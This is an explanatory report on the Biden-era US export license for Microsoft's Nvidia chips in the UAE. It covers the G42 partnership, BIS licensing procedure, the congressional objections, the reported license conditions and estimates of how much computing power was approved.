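# The Biden-era export license for Microsoft's Nvidia chips in the UAE

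## Why Microsoft needed a license: US chip controls, G42 and the April 2024 deal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship advanced AI chips to a data center it operates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as part of its partnership with the Emirati AI company G42. The approval became public on 7 December 2024, when Axios reported it in *Scoop* (2024), citing unnamed people familiar with the deal. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Axios could not establish who made the chips, but in November 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had obtained licenses for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration.

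An export license is government permission for one or more specific shipments of controlled goods, usually with conditions. Microsoft needed one because the US government had extended its chip controls to the UAE less than a year earlier. Its application drew unusual attention because of G42's history with China.

### How an export license works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licenses. *Part 748*, its regulation on license applications, allows only a person in the United States to apply to export goods from the country and requires the applicant to be the exporter. A foreign buyer such as G42 can act only through an authorized American agent. The applicant must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. BIS keeps information from applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary in charge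 of the bureau approves its release, which helps explain why the terms of Microsoft's license have become public only through unnamed sources and the company's own remarks.

The Bureau's *Part 750* describes the review process. BIS considers the goods, their intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. It acts on an application or refers it to other departments within nine days of registering it. Defense, State and Energy may review any application they choose. Defense and State handle goods controlled for "regional stability", the legal heading that covers AI chips, while Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection.

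If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a dissenting department can appeal to two higher bodies in turn and then to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, but that period can be paused while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, checks the recipient or waits for assurances from a foreign government. Most applications are much more routine. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics, in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

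A license covers only the goods, uses and parties that the applicant described, and a false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke a license without notice. It can inspect recipients for compliance with the terms, both before it grants a license and after the goods arrive. Officials at the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard licensing provisions, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

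### The October 2023 rule

BIS first put special controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the government had also told it to seek licenses for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Fox Business noted in *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries* that the filing did not make clear which countries were affected.

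The public rule, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), followed in October and took effect on 17 November 2023. It relies on Country Groups, the categories US export rules use to classify countries. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:1 reflects national security concerns, and group D:4, which included the UAE, reflects concerns about missile technology. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country in these three groups, unless the country also belonged to one of two favored groups, A:5 and A:6. BIS gave diversion to China and Macau as its reason. Diversion means passing exported goods, or the use of them, to someone the license does not allow.

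Emirati officials resented the classification. When researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, visited the UAE in late 2024 for *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, one official objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors" and pointed to the country's record of working with the United States on space and nuclear energy.

The destination was only half of the test. BIS also looked at where the recipient had its headquarters and, if it was a subsidiary, where its ultimate parent did. The two facts together set the starting point for each application:

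| Destination of the chips | Headquarters or ultimate parent of the recipient | Starting point for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 or D:4 country, such as the UAE | Outside D:5 and Macau | Presumption of approval |
| D:1 or D:4 country, such as the UAE | In D:5 or Macau | Presumption of denial |
| D:5 country or Macau | Anywhere | Presumption of denial |

A Chinese cloud company could therefore not avoid the controls by building its data center in Dubai. Building in a country outside the three groups would not help either, because the license requirement applied worldwide to companies whose headquarters or parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers abroad to keep training AI models. It confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this part of the 2023 rule was still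 in force.

On paper, Microsoft was well placed to get a license. It is an American company, the UAE was in D:4, and the rule set a presumption of approval. The same presumption covered G42, an Emirati company with an Emirati parent. But where a company is headquartered reveals little about who uses its chips. Customers can rent computing power over the internet without touching the hardware, and in the same rule BIS asked the public how to deal with cloud customers who train powerful models that way. The rule left that problem unresolved, and it was hard to ignore with G42 as Microsoft's partner.

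### G42 and its links to China

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its ruler, chairs G42. His private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company. Other backers include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. G42 works on AI, biotechnology and surveillance, and helped build Jais, an Arabic chatbot. Axios reported in *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, became an American citizen and later gave up that citizenship for an Emirati one.

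Several G42 executives, including Xiao, had ties to DarkMatter, an Emirati cyberintelligence and hacking firm, The New York Times reported in *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. Xiao had also led a firm involved in launching ToTok, a messaging app that US intelligence agencies considered an Emirati spying tool. According to CSIS, DarkMatter dissolved after a public scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. G42's Chinese connections included its use of Huawei telecom equipment and its partnership with BGI, a genetics company that US officials suspected of helping the Chinese government with surveillance.

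Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, used these links to argue for sanctions. On 3 January 2024 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asking her department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. This is the BIS list of companies and people that cannot receive controlled US goods without a license. Ten of the 13 had names that included Hong Kong or a mainland Chinese city, and five of those ten were DarkMatter companies. Gallagher asked for a detailed explanation by 2 February for any company that Commerce decided not to list.

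His letter argued that American technology could leak through G42. Xiao had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, and served as executive director of its Beijing offshoot. BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023, but he wrote that BGI could still draw on G42's analytical abilities and that Huawei might gain access to advanced hardware and cloud computing through G42. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), lists Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI among the American companies doing business with G42.

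Gallagher inferred a "significant risk" of diversion from corporate and personal connections described in press reports and in documents his committee had reviewed. His letter gives no instance of G42 handing restricted American chips to a Chinese company, but BIS does not need one to add a company to the Entity List. It can list a company that poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, as it explained in another listing decision (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Each listed company also gets its own review policy, so G42 could have lost the presumption of approval if it had been listed.

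### The break with China

In 2023, before Gallagher wrote, G42 reached an understanding with BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). G42 also came under public pressure that November, when The New York Times reported on its ties to Chinese companies. Within weeks, G42 announced that it was cutting off its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He also gave a commercial reason, saying that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain" (Fortune, 2023).

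A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the threat of punishment in Bloomberg's account, though they may both be true if G42 saw what Washington wanted. The sales became public in February 2024, when G42's investment arm, 42XFund, told the Financial Times that it had sold all its investments in China. Gallagher said on 10 February that he was glad to see G42 reduce its exposure (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024).

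G42's claim that it removed Chinese hardware is easier to believe, because Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei machines being stripped out and discarded. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, though a G42 representative conceded that a sizable part of it had already lost much of its value.

By the summer, G42's sale of its Chinese investments looked less convincing. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com (*Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund*). Lunate belongs to International Holding Co., a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon and majority-owned by Royal Group, G42's parent. The Chinese assets had therefore left G42 but stayed within the sheikh's business empire.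 It is unclear whether this broke a promise, because nobody has published what G42 agreed to do with the assets. If it agreed only to remove them from its own books, it did so. CSIS judged that the transfer looked "more of a reorganization than true divestment". It also found it odd that Beijing had not publicly complained about G42, since it had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, and wondered whether the two governments had reached a quiet arrangement.

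### The investment and the assurance agreement

Microsoft and G42 announced their partnership on 16 April 2024. Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The companies did not disclose the size of the stake (Al-Monitor, 2024). G42 would run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and pay for it, so much of the money would flow back to Microsoft. G42 could also sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips.

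The Biden administration was heavily involved in the deal. The idea grew out of White House meetings in 2023, where national security aides asked technology executives how business deals might tie foreign companies closer to the United States. Raimondo traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out.

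The investment came with a security contract between Microsoft and G42 called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is not a treaty. Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export compliance, data handling, responsible use of AI and customer checks. The safeguards were not public when Reuters published *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* in May 2024. The details below come from press reports, several of which rely on Microsoft executives.

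- **Audits.** Microsoft may audit how G42 uses its technology, as The New York Times reported.
- **Customer checks.** G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, under a "know your customer" rule like those that banks follow, and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. US regulators had proposed a similar rule for cloud companies but had not enacted it, so on this point the contract went further than the law.
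- **Surveillance.** G42 may not use the technology for surveillance, a line of business in which it was already active.
- **Governments and militaries.** G42 must ask permission before it shares the technology with other governments or militaries. CSIS understood this to mean Microsoft's permission. The published descriptions leave open how the clause applies to the UAE's own government, whose national security adviser chairs the company.
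- **Changes in US law.** G42 must comply with American regulations as they evolve.
- **Penalties.** If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that it would not have to rely on Emirati courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries.

The London clause addresses the worry that an Emirati court might hesitate to rule against a company under the national security adviser. It also leaves enforcement to Microsoft, which would have to bring a claim against G42, a company it partly owns and sells cloud services to. The US government was not a party to the contract and had no separate accord with the UAE. Its leverage came from what the companies still needed from it. Raimondo said that her department had been "extensively briefed" and was comfortable with the agreement, and Smith described the provisions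 for her approval as "informal".

Raimondo's approval of the partnership did not cover the chips. She told The New York Times in April that the agreement "does not authorize the transfer of artificial intelligence, or AI models ...". GPUs are the processors that AI developers use to build and run their systems. G42 was to get computing power from Microsoft's data center in the UAE, and a possible second phase would send it restricted chips and perhaps model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A Commerce spokesperson told Reuters that the existing license requirements still applied to the chips. Microsoft could invest in G42, audit it and take it to arbitration, but it could not ship the restricted processors to Abu Dhabi without BIS approval.

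## The dispute in Washington before approval, May to September 2024

When Microsoft and G42 announced their partnership in April 2024, Raimondo said that it did not authorize the transfer of AI models or processors. In an interview published on 22 May, Brad Smith told Reuters that the partnership could move to a second phase, in which Microsoft would export advanced chips and perhaps model weights. He had no firm timeline, according to *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (Nellis, 2024).

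### The second phase

Raimondo was describing the agreement as signed, and Smith was describing a later step that would need a license from her department, so strictly speaking they did not contradict each other. But the companies were already in preliminary talks about that step, and congressional staff were learning of it only from briefings after the announcement, as Politico reported in *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024), so Raimondo's assurance looked incomplete to them.

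Model weights posed a harder security problem than chips, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Smith acknowledged that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and he thought the promising methods were at least a year away. In the meantime, Microsoft was considering other protections, including a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center that would hold the chips and weights and be open to few people. The vault would help against an intruder or a dishonest employee, but it would not stop a customer from renting the chips over the internet and using them for a Chinese company. To prevent that, Microsoft would still depend on the customer checks in its assurance agreement with G42.

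The license requirement covered only the chips, and no regulation restricted the export of AI models. McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was working with members of both parties on a bill to give officials clearer power over model exports. The bill advanced the week of Smith's interview. Until such a bill passed, the chip license was the government's best opportunity to set terms for model weights too.

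Microsoft executives named Turkey and Egypt as places where the technology might go after the UAE. Nellis reported that Smith expected the government to eventually adopt export rules that applied broadly, "and not just to Microsoft and G42".

### Conflicting briefings

A Republican aide on the Foreign Affairs Committee told Politico that Commerce had described the deal to congressional staff as "a totally commercial transaction" in which the government played no part, while Microsoft had called it Raimondo's "brainchild". Microsoft had briefed the committee twice in the previous month, and Commerce had briefed it once.

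When Politico asked about this, a Commerce spokesperson said the department's authority over the deal covered only export controls. A senior administration official said the White House had encouraged several American firms to explore opportunities in the UAE but did not vet their contract terms. These statements fit Microsoft's version if the administration promoted the deal and left the drafting to the companies. The New York Times had reported in April that the administration largely orchestrated the deal, which also makes "totally commercial" hard to accept.

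The aide's more serious concern was that Raimondo had already promised G42 licenses for future chip exports, perhaps without the support of other agencies. A Commerce official called this "incorrect" and said it showed a misunderstanding of how export controls work. The official had a point, since other departments could contest a license that Commerce wanted to grant. Raimondo could still have told G42 what she hoped to deliver, but the only evidence that she did is the aide's unattributed remark.

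### The case for approval

Tarun Chhabra, the White House technology adviser, defended the partnership at a Council on Foreign Relations event in June. He said Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence, and that Microsoft offered those countries an alternative to Huawei. He added that officials were closely watching how the region's governments and companies would protect American technology (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

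Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Politico that he had "complete confidence" in the administration's due diligence. He regarded the UAE as an important ally with a calming influence on its region. He said, "We should welcome countries who choose to align themselves with the United States."

G42 had already removed Huawei equipment, at some cost, and supporters could ask what more it had to do. Refusing the chips after that would have given other countries little reason to give up Chinese hardware. Emirati officials also wanted to know what more was required. One told CSIS that the government hesitated to move further away from China until Washington explained what would earn the UAE a better place in the Country Groups.

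Supporters also argued that delay helped China. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting the slow approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials, and pointed to its top-tier sponsorship of a Dubai technology fair in October 2024. An official at the UAE's foreign ministry also described heavy Chinese pressure. Both had an interest in faster approvals, and both spoke late in the year, around or after the time Microsoft got its license. However, CSIS noted that US export controls limited the quality and number of AI chips that China could make, so the UAE could not easily have bought an equivalent data center from a Chinese supplier. A long delay might still have damaged relations, but it was unlikely to make the UAE switch quickly to Chinese suppliers.

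Microsoft officials went further, claiming that approval would "lock" the UAE into American technology because moving to another cloud system would be costly. CSIS was skeptical. Large AI companies employ engineers who can move software between systems, and G42 was already buying from several chip suppliers so that its customers would not have to care whose hardware they used. But those suppliers, including Cerebras and Qualcomm, were also American, so G42 could avoid depending on Microsoft more easily than it could avoid depending on the United States.

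### The case against

Senator Marco Rubio of Florida, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected to the administration's whole approach. He told Politico that Commerce was "not adequately safeguarding our advanced technologies" and was pushing American companies into deals that might endanger national security. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, supported such deals as a way for American innovation and values to lead abroad, provided they protected "the crown jewels of our intellectual property".

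Critics doubted that G42 had cut its ties to China. Bloomberg reported in July that some Pentagon officials shared that doubt, citing the transfer of G42's Chinese investments to Lunate. Their opinion mattered more than most because the Defense Department reviews license applications. G42 also had a possible connection to China through its business partners. It owned 60 percent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, and the state-owned telecom company e& owned the other 40 percent. According to CSIS, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks that covered data centers. This shows that G42's promises about its own equipment did not bind every company involved in the project, though not that Huawei had access to Microsoft's sites.

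The UAE's wider relations with China gave critics further reason for caution. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by Emirati estimates, up 34 percent in two years. In July 2024, with the license still undecided, the two countries' air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang. CSIS wrote that the exercise might have given the Chinese military intelligence about Western combat aircraft. A senior Emirati strategist told the think tank that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. Emirati officials said they would decouple from China in AI, so the dispute was partly over whether the UAE could keep AI separate while continuing to trade, hold air exercises and build telecom networks with China.

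McCaul objected mainly to the process. Two companies had negotiated the safeguards in private, and he told Nellis that Congress had still not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch. He was "concerned the right guardrails are not in place" to protect American technology from Chinese espionage. Without the text, neither he nor the administration's supporters could show which guardrails were in place.

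### What Congress could see and what it could not block

McCaul told Politico in May that he would use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to review every license that Commerce had granted or would grant under the deal.

The act's confidentiality rules, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, keep license files from the public but not from Congress. Commerce must make a file available if the chair or senior minority member of a committee with the appropriate jurisdiction requests it. McCaul and the committee's leading Democrat therefore each had a right to request and read Microsoft's application and the conditions attached to any approval.

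He could not freely publish what he read, because members may not disclose information that an applicant submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The right of access did not include the power to delay or veto a license. Commerce could grant one while a committee was still reading the file, or before the committee had asked for it. Congress would have had to pass a law to stop the shipment against the administration's wishes.

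Lawmakers have since added a reporting requirement and proposed a veto, but neither would have changed Microsoft's case. An August 2025 amendment requires Commerce to send Congress an annual report on some licenses. Lawmakers could already request this information, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, the report covers only companies that are on certain US restricted lists and located in D:5 countries, and G42 meets neither condition.

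The proposed veto is in the AI Overwatch Act, a bill from Brian Mast, McCaul's successor as chairman. It would give Congress 30 days to block exports of advanced AI chips by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI Overwatch Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. As introduced, it applied to China, Russia and four other adversaries, not to the UAE. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

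### The letter of 10 July

In the summer of 2024, the committee chairmen could review the deal, ask questions and raise objections. On 10 July McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had succeeded Gallagher at the Select Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the White House national security adviser. They wanted the deal scrutinised before it went ahead, but their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), did not ask him to stop it. They supported his work with companies like Microsoft and described "numerous productive conversations" with the company. The Select Committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) also acknowledged that the deal "could be very positive for America".

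The chairmen asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine the ties of G42 and its subsidiaries and affiliates to the Chinese Communist Party, military and state. They also asked it to assess the risk that American technology would reach China through the partnership, whether as hardware or as research and engineering knowledge. They wanted the results before Microsoft transferred "any technology, services, or research" to G42. Taken literally, this condition would have delayed even the cloud services in the first phase.

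They asked for briefings on the underlying intelligence and the planned safeguards before the administration approved the second phase. They said this phase would need "significantly more robust" protections than the first, but did not specify any. They also wanted Congress to help write a general framework for who could receive chips and model weights.

They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls. This claim went further than Gallagher's January letter, but they named none of the entities. They also cited the UAE president's visit to Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. They dated the visit to "earlier this month", but the Chinese state news report in their footnote is from 30 May.

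Sullivan's office did not publicly commit to the assessment. A spokesperson said the administration talked regularly with lawmakers and Sullivan looked forward to continuing that dialogue, as Alper and Bing (2024) reported in *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI*. Microsoft said national security would remain a principal priority. A Select Committee aide told reporters that, after talking to Microsoft, the lawmakers expected it to export both model weights and chips for training models.

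There appears to be no public report that the council delivered the assessment, but this is weak evidence that it didn't, because the work would probably have been secret. In its press release *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024), the Foreign Affairs Committee described the chairmen's requested briefing as classified.

If later press reports are right, intelligence agencies had already studied G42 by then. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the company could be trusted with American technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Jerusalem Post in July 2026. The officer examined G42's leadership, partners and security practices, then became a channel for telling Emirati officials what changes Washington expected. The work reportedly eased suspicions of G42, but it was not the joint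 assessment that the chairmen requested. The officer was also helping G42 meet American demands, and so was not a fully detached judge of whether it had done so.

Other intelligence suggested the opposite. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* noted that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called the report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). The alleged transfer involved flight software rather than American chips and came before G42's break with China. Even so, the chairmen were asking the council to describe this kind of history.

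### The canceled meetings

Days after the letter, Select Committee staff from both parties traveled to the Gulf. They planned to discuss chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia during their visit of 16–19 July, but the UAE canceled their meetings with G42 and Emirati officials. A committee spokesperson told Reuters that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had "personally intervened" and had cited the letter to Sullivan, Alper reported that month.

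The embassy blamed "a miscommunication around the visit" and said it had learned of the delegation only shortly before its scheduled arrival. It also said it had met many of the committee's members and staff in recent months. Its quoted statement did not address the claim about the ambassador, which came only from the unnamed spokesperson. G42 referred questions to the Emirati government.

The spokesperson said Saudi officials did meet the delegation and were "very eager" to do so. The cancellation left the committee with "even more concerns" about Microsoft's deal, and the spokesperson predicted closer congressional oversight.

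The administration also had its own reasons for moving slowly on the license. Bloomberg reported in July that officials had been holding back licenses for Nvidia's H100 chips in the Middle East for months while they worked out an AI security strategy for the Gulf. The presumption of approval in the 2023 rule had not led to a quick decision. In September, Smith told the Financial Times that the government needed to provide "clarity and consistency" on export controls.

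According to one of Axios's sources, Commerce approved Microsoft's license in September, about two months after McCaul and Moolenaar had asked the administration to wait for an intelligence assessment. President Biden also received the UAE's president in Washington that month, and their governments agreed to cooperate on AI, though the timing alone does not connect the visit to the license. Whether McCaul and Moolenaar got the stronger safeguards they wanted depends on the conditions Commerce attached.

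## What the license allowed, what it required and how far its conditions reached

Only one of Axios's three unnamed sources gave the September date. The other two described the approval and most of the reported conditions. If the date is right, the license went unreported for more than two months. Three days after the Axios report, Commerce had not announced the license, as Nover (2024) noted for GZERO Media. Reuters repeated the story but could not confirm it.

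The date of the approval is less certain than the approval itself. CSIS, whose researchers were in the UAE in October, dated it only to "late 2024". The researchers also described Microsoft officials explaining what would happen if Washington approved the company's chip exports, which is odd if Microsoft already had a license, though it may have been waiting for another. In November 2025, Microsoft confirmed that it had received "licenses" under Biden for Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 chips. It did not say how many there were or when they were granted, so Axios may have described only one of several. Axios gave the facility's location only as "the UAE".

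### Why the text is secret

The U.S. Code keeps both Microsoft's application and the license itself confidential. Journalists cannot obtain the license through a freedom of information request, and no Secretary of Commerce appears to have used the power to release it. The rule covers information the government holds. Microsoft has its own copy of the license but has described the conditions only in general terms.

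McCaul had used his right to request license files before. In 2023 BIS gave him information on license applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS explained this in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), a statement accompanying the committee's breakdown of the data. No committee appears to have published anything similar about Microsoft's licenses.

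Some terms are known because they apply to every license. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, a license for hardware caps the quantity and dollar value of the goods. It normally lasts four years, so one issued in September 2024 would expire in September 2028 unless BIS chose another date. The exporter, Microsoft, must keep records and is responsible for all the conditions except those directed at someone else. It must also inform the other parties in writing of the conditions that apply to them.

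The license's special conditions end if the chips later become eligible for export without a license, although general export rules still apply and BIS can still punish earlier violations. BIS can also revise a license while it is in force. GAO recommended that Commerce consult the other reviewing departments before changing license conditions, and Commerce agreed.

### The reported conditions

| Reported term | Where it comes from |
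|---|---|
| Microsoft must keep out personnel who are from D:5 countries or on the Entity List | Two unnamed sources, cited by Axios |
| Microsoft must keep out people under Treasury sanctions | One unnamed source, cited by Axios |
| Nobody may use the facility or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries | Two unnamed sources, cited by Axios |
| Entity List restrictions, conformity inspections, notice to BIS of noncompliance, record keeping and computer security monitoring | G42 documents shown to CSIS, which does not identify the license |
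| "Strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" | Microsoft, on the record, about all its Biden-era licenses |

According to Axios, the access restrictions cover people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. The mention of people in China makes most sense if "access" includes logging in over the internet, since they could not physically enter a building in the UAE from there. Axios does not say whether it does, and the reach of the restrictions depends heavily on this.

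The country group in the D:5 rule includes Russia and Venezuela as well as China, and it follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes, as BIS notes in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. If the license refers to the group without naming its members, a change to the embargo list could change who may enter the data center. The Entity List and Treasury rules can also exclude people from countries outside the group, because those restrictions depend on whom the US government has listed.

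It is less clear whether being "from" a D:5 country refers to citizenship, birthplace or residence. The reported wording does not establish, for instance, whether G42's Chinese-born chief executive, Peng Xiao, could enter. This is a practical problem for Microsoft, whose staff in the UAE represent 40 nationalities.

The reported training ban would stop a Chinese company from using the facility to develop a model, but it does not mention inference, which means running finished models for users. CSIS reported that Microsoft's Emirati data centers would mostly do inference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training.

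The requirements in G42's documents mostly concern enforcement. Inspections can show whether a site matches the license, and records let investigators reconstruct how a violation happened. The government has no permanent presence in the building, so the duty to notify BIS matters, but it relies on companies to report their own failures. CSIS does not say who carries out the inspections or how often. The documents probably describe terms like those in Microsoft's license, since they too mention the Entity List and CSIS saw them around the time of the approval.

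A G42 executive complained to CSIS that compliance had made the company's costs "too high" and that customers were leaving for competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted the US government to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere. G42 had an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint suggests that at least some of its controls had practical effects.

### How many chips

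Microsoft reported that its Biden-era licenses had let it build up computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The number of physical chips was smaller because this measure counts a newer chip as several A100s. Microsoft has not published that number or its conversion method.

Nvidia's specifications give a reasonable estimate. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second, or 312 teraflops, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, according to Nvidia (2021). For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraflops, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros. Without it, the H100 reaches about 989 teraflops, or 3.17 times the A100's speed. If all of Microsoft's chips had been H100s, their number would have been:

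21,500 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 6,800

If Microsoft's chips in the UAE had all been A100s, there would have been 21,500. Microsoft also had H100s and H200s, so the true number is between 21,500 and the smaller number it would have had if they were all H100s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it does not change this range. With 5,000 A100s, for example, Microsoft would have needed about 5,200 of the newer chips to match the computing power of 21,500 A100s. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Microsoft had "more than 21,000" Nvidia chips in the country, which would be right only if nearly all were A100s.

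G42 and Khazna were building three more data centers for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. CSIS estimated that a 30-megawatt site could hold about 15,000 H100s and that all three sites could hold nearly 100,000. At the low end of the range, Microsoft's Biden-era chips would have filled less than half of one 30-megawatt site. Even 21,500 A100s would probably have fit in one. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so scaling CSIS's estimate by power draw gives about 25 megawatts for that many A100s.

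CSIS called the approved clusters "relatively modest". They were small beside the 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI was reportedly raising money to buy in November 2024. They were also too small for Microsoft's needs. Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE before it received new licenses in September 2025, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

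### The data center that CSIS visited

The best outside account of security at one of these sites comes from the CSIS trip in October 2024. Two people from CSIS and one each from RAND and Carnegie wrote the report, after traveling with a larger group of American scholars. CSIS arranged some meetings itself and others with help from the Emirati embassy in Washington, whose suggestions the group was free to refuse. The UAE government paid for some members' travel and lodging, while RAND paid for its own. CSIS paid for the research and writing from its general funds, and it states in the report that the UAE had no say in the content before publication.

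The authors toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They did not say whether it was the facility in Axios's report or whether it held any of the licensed chips. Its size matches none of the three centers then under construction.

G42 said that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, on top of the export license requirements and ordinary data center security. A G42 executive claimed that the company went further than either Microsoft or the US government required. But CSIS observed that many of the controls looked like those of any large commercial data center. It also cited a September 2024 Semafor report that the data centers used "military-grade encryption" and that Pentagon contractors audited them for weaknesses China might exploit. CSIS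 did not describe seeing such an audit.

They concluded that the security appeared consistent with normal US commercial practice, but that they could not fully verify G42's claims. Visitors on a tour can see guards and locked doors, but it is much harder for them to judge how well a company monitors its networks or vets its customers.

The larger doubt in the CSIS paper was whether commercial standards were good enough. Companies usually design such controls to protect privacy and stop criminals, but an intelligence service can mount a much more determined attack. The paper cited a RAND analysis that found AI companies and cloud providers everywhere, including in the United States, fell far short of the security needed to protect model weights, so moving the chips from Abu Dhabi to Virginia would not have solved the problem. The paper urged Washington to state what further controls it wanted,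 and where, if it considered the existing ones inadequate. It supported Microsoft's projects in the UAE but advised Washington to "proceed with caution" on the country's wider AI plans.

### Four risks

American technology could leak from the data center if someone removed the chips, a customer rented them under a false identity, or a thief copied model weights. An employee could help with any of these. The reported terms deal with some of these risks better than others, but the license may include terms that press reports left out.

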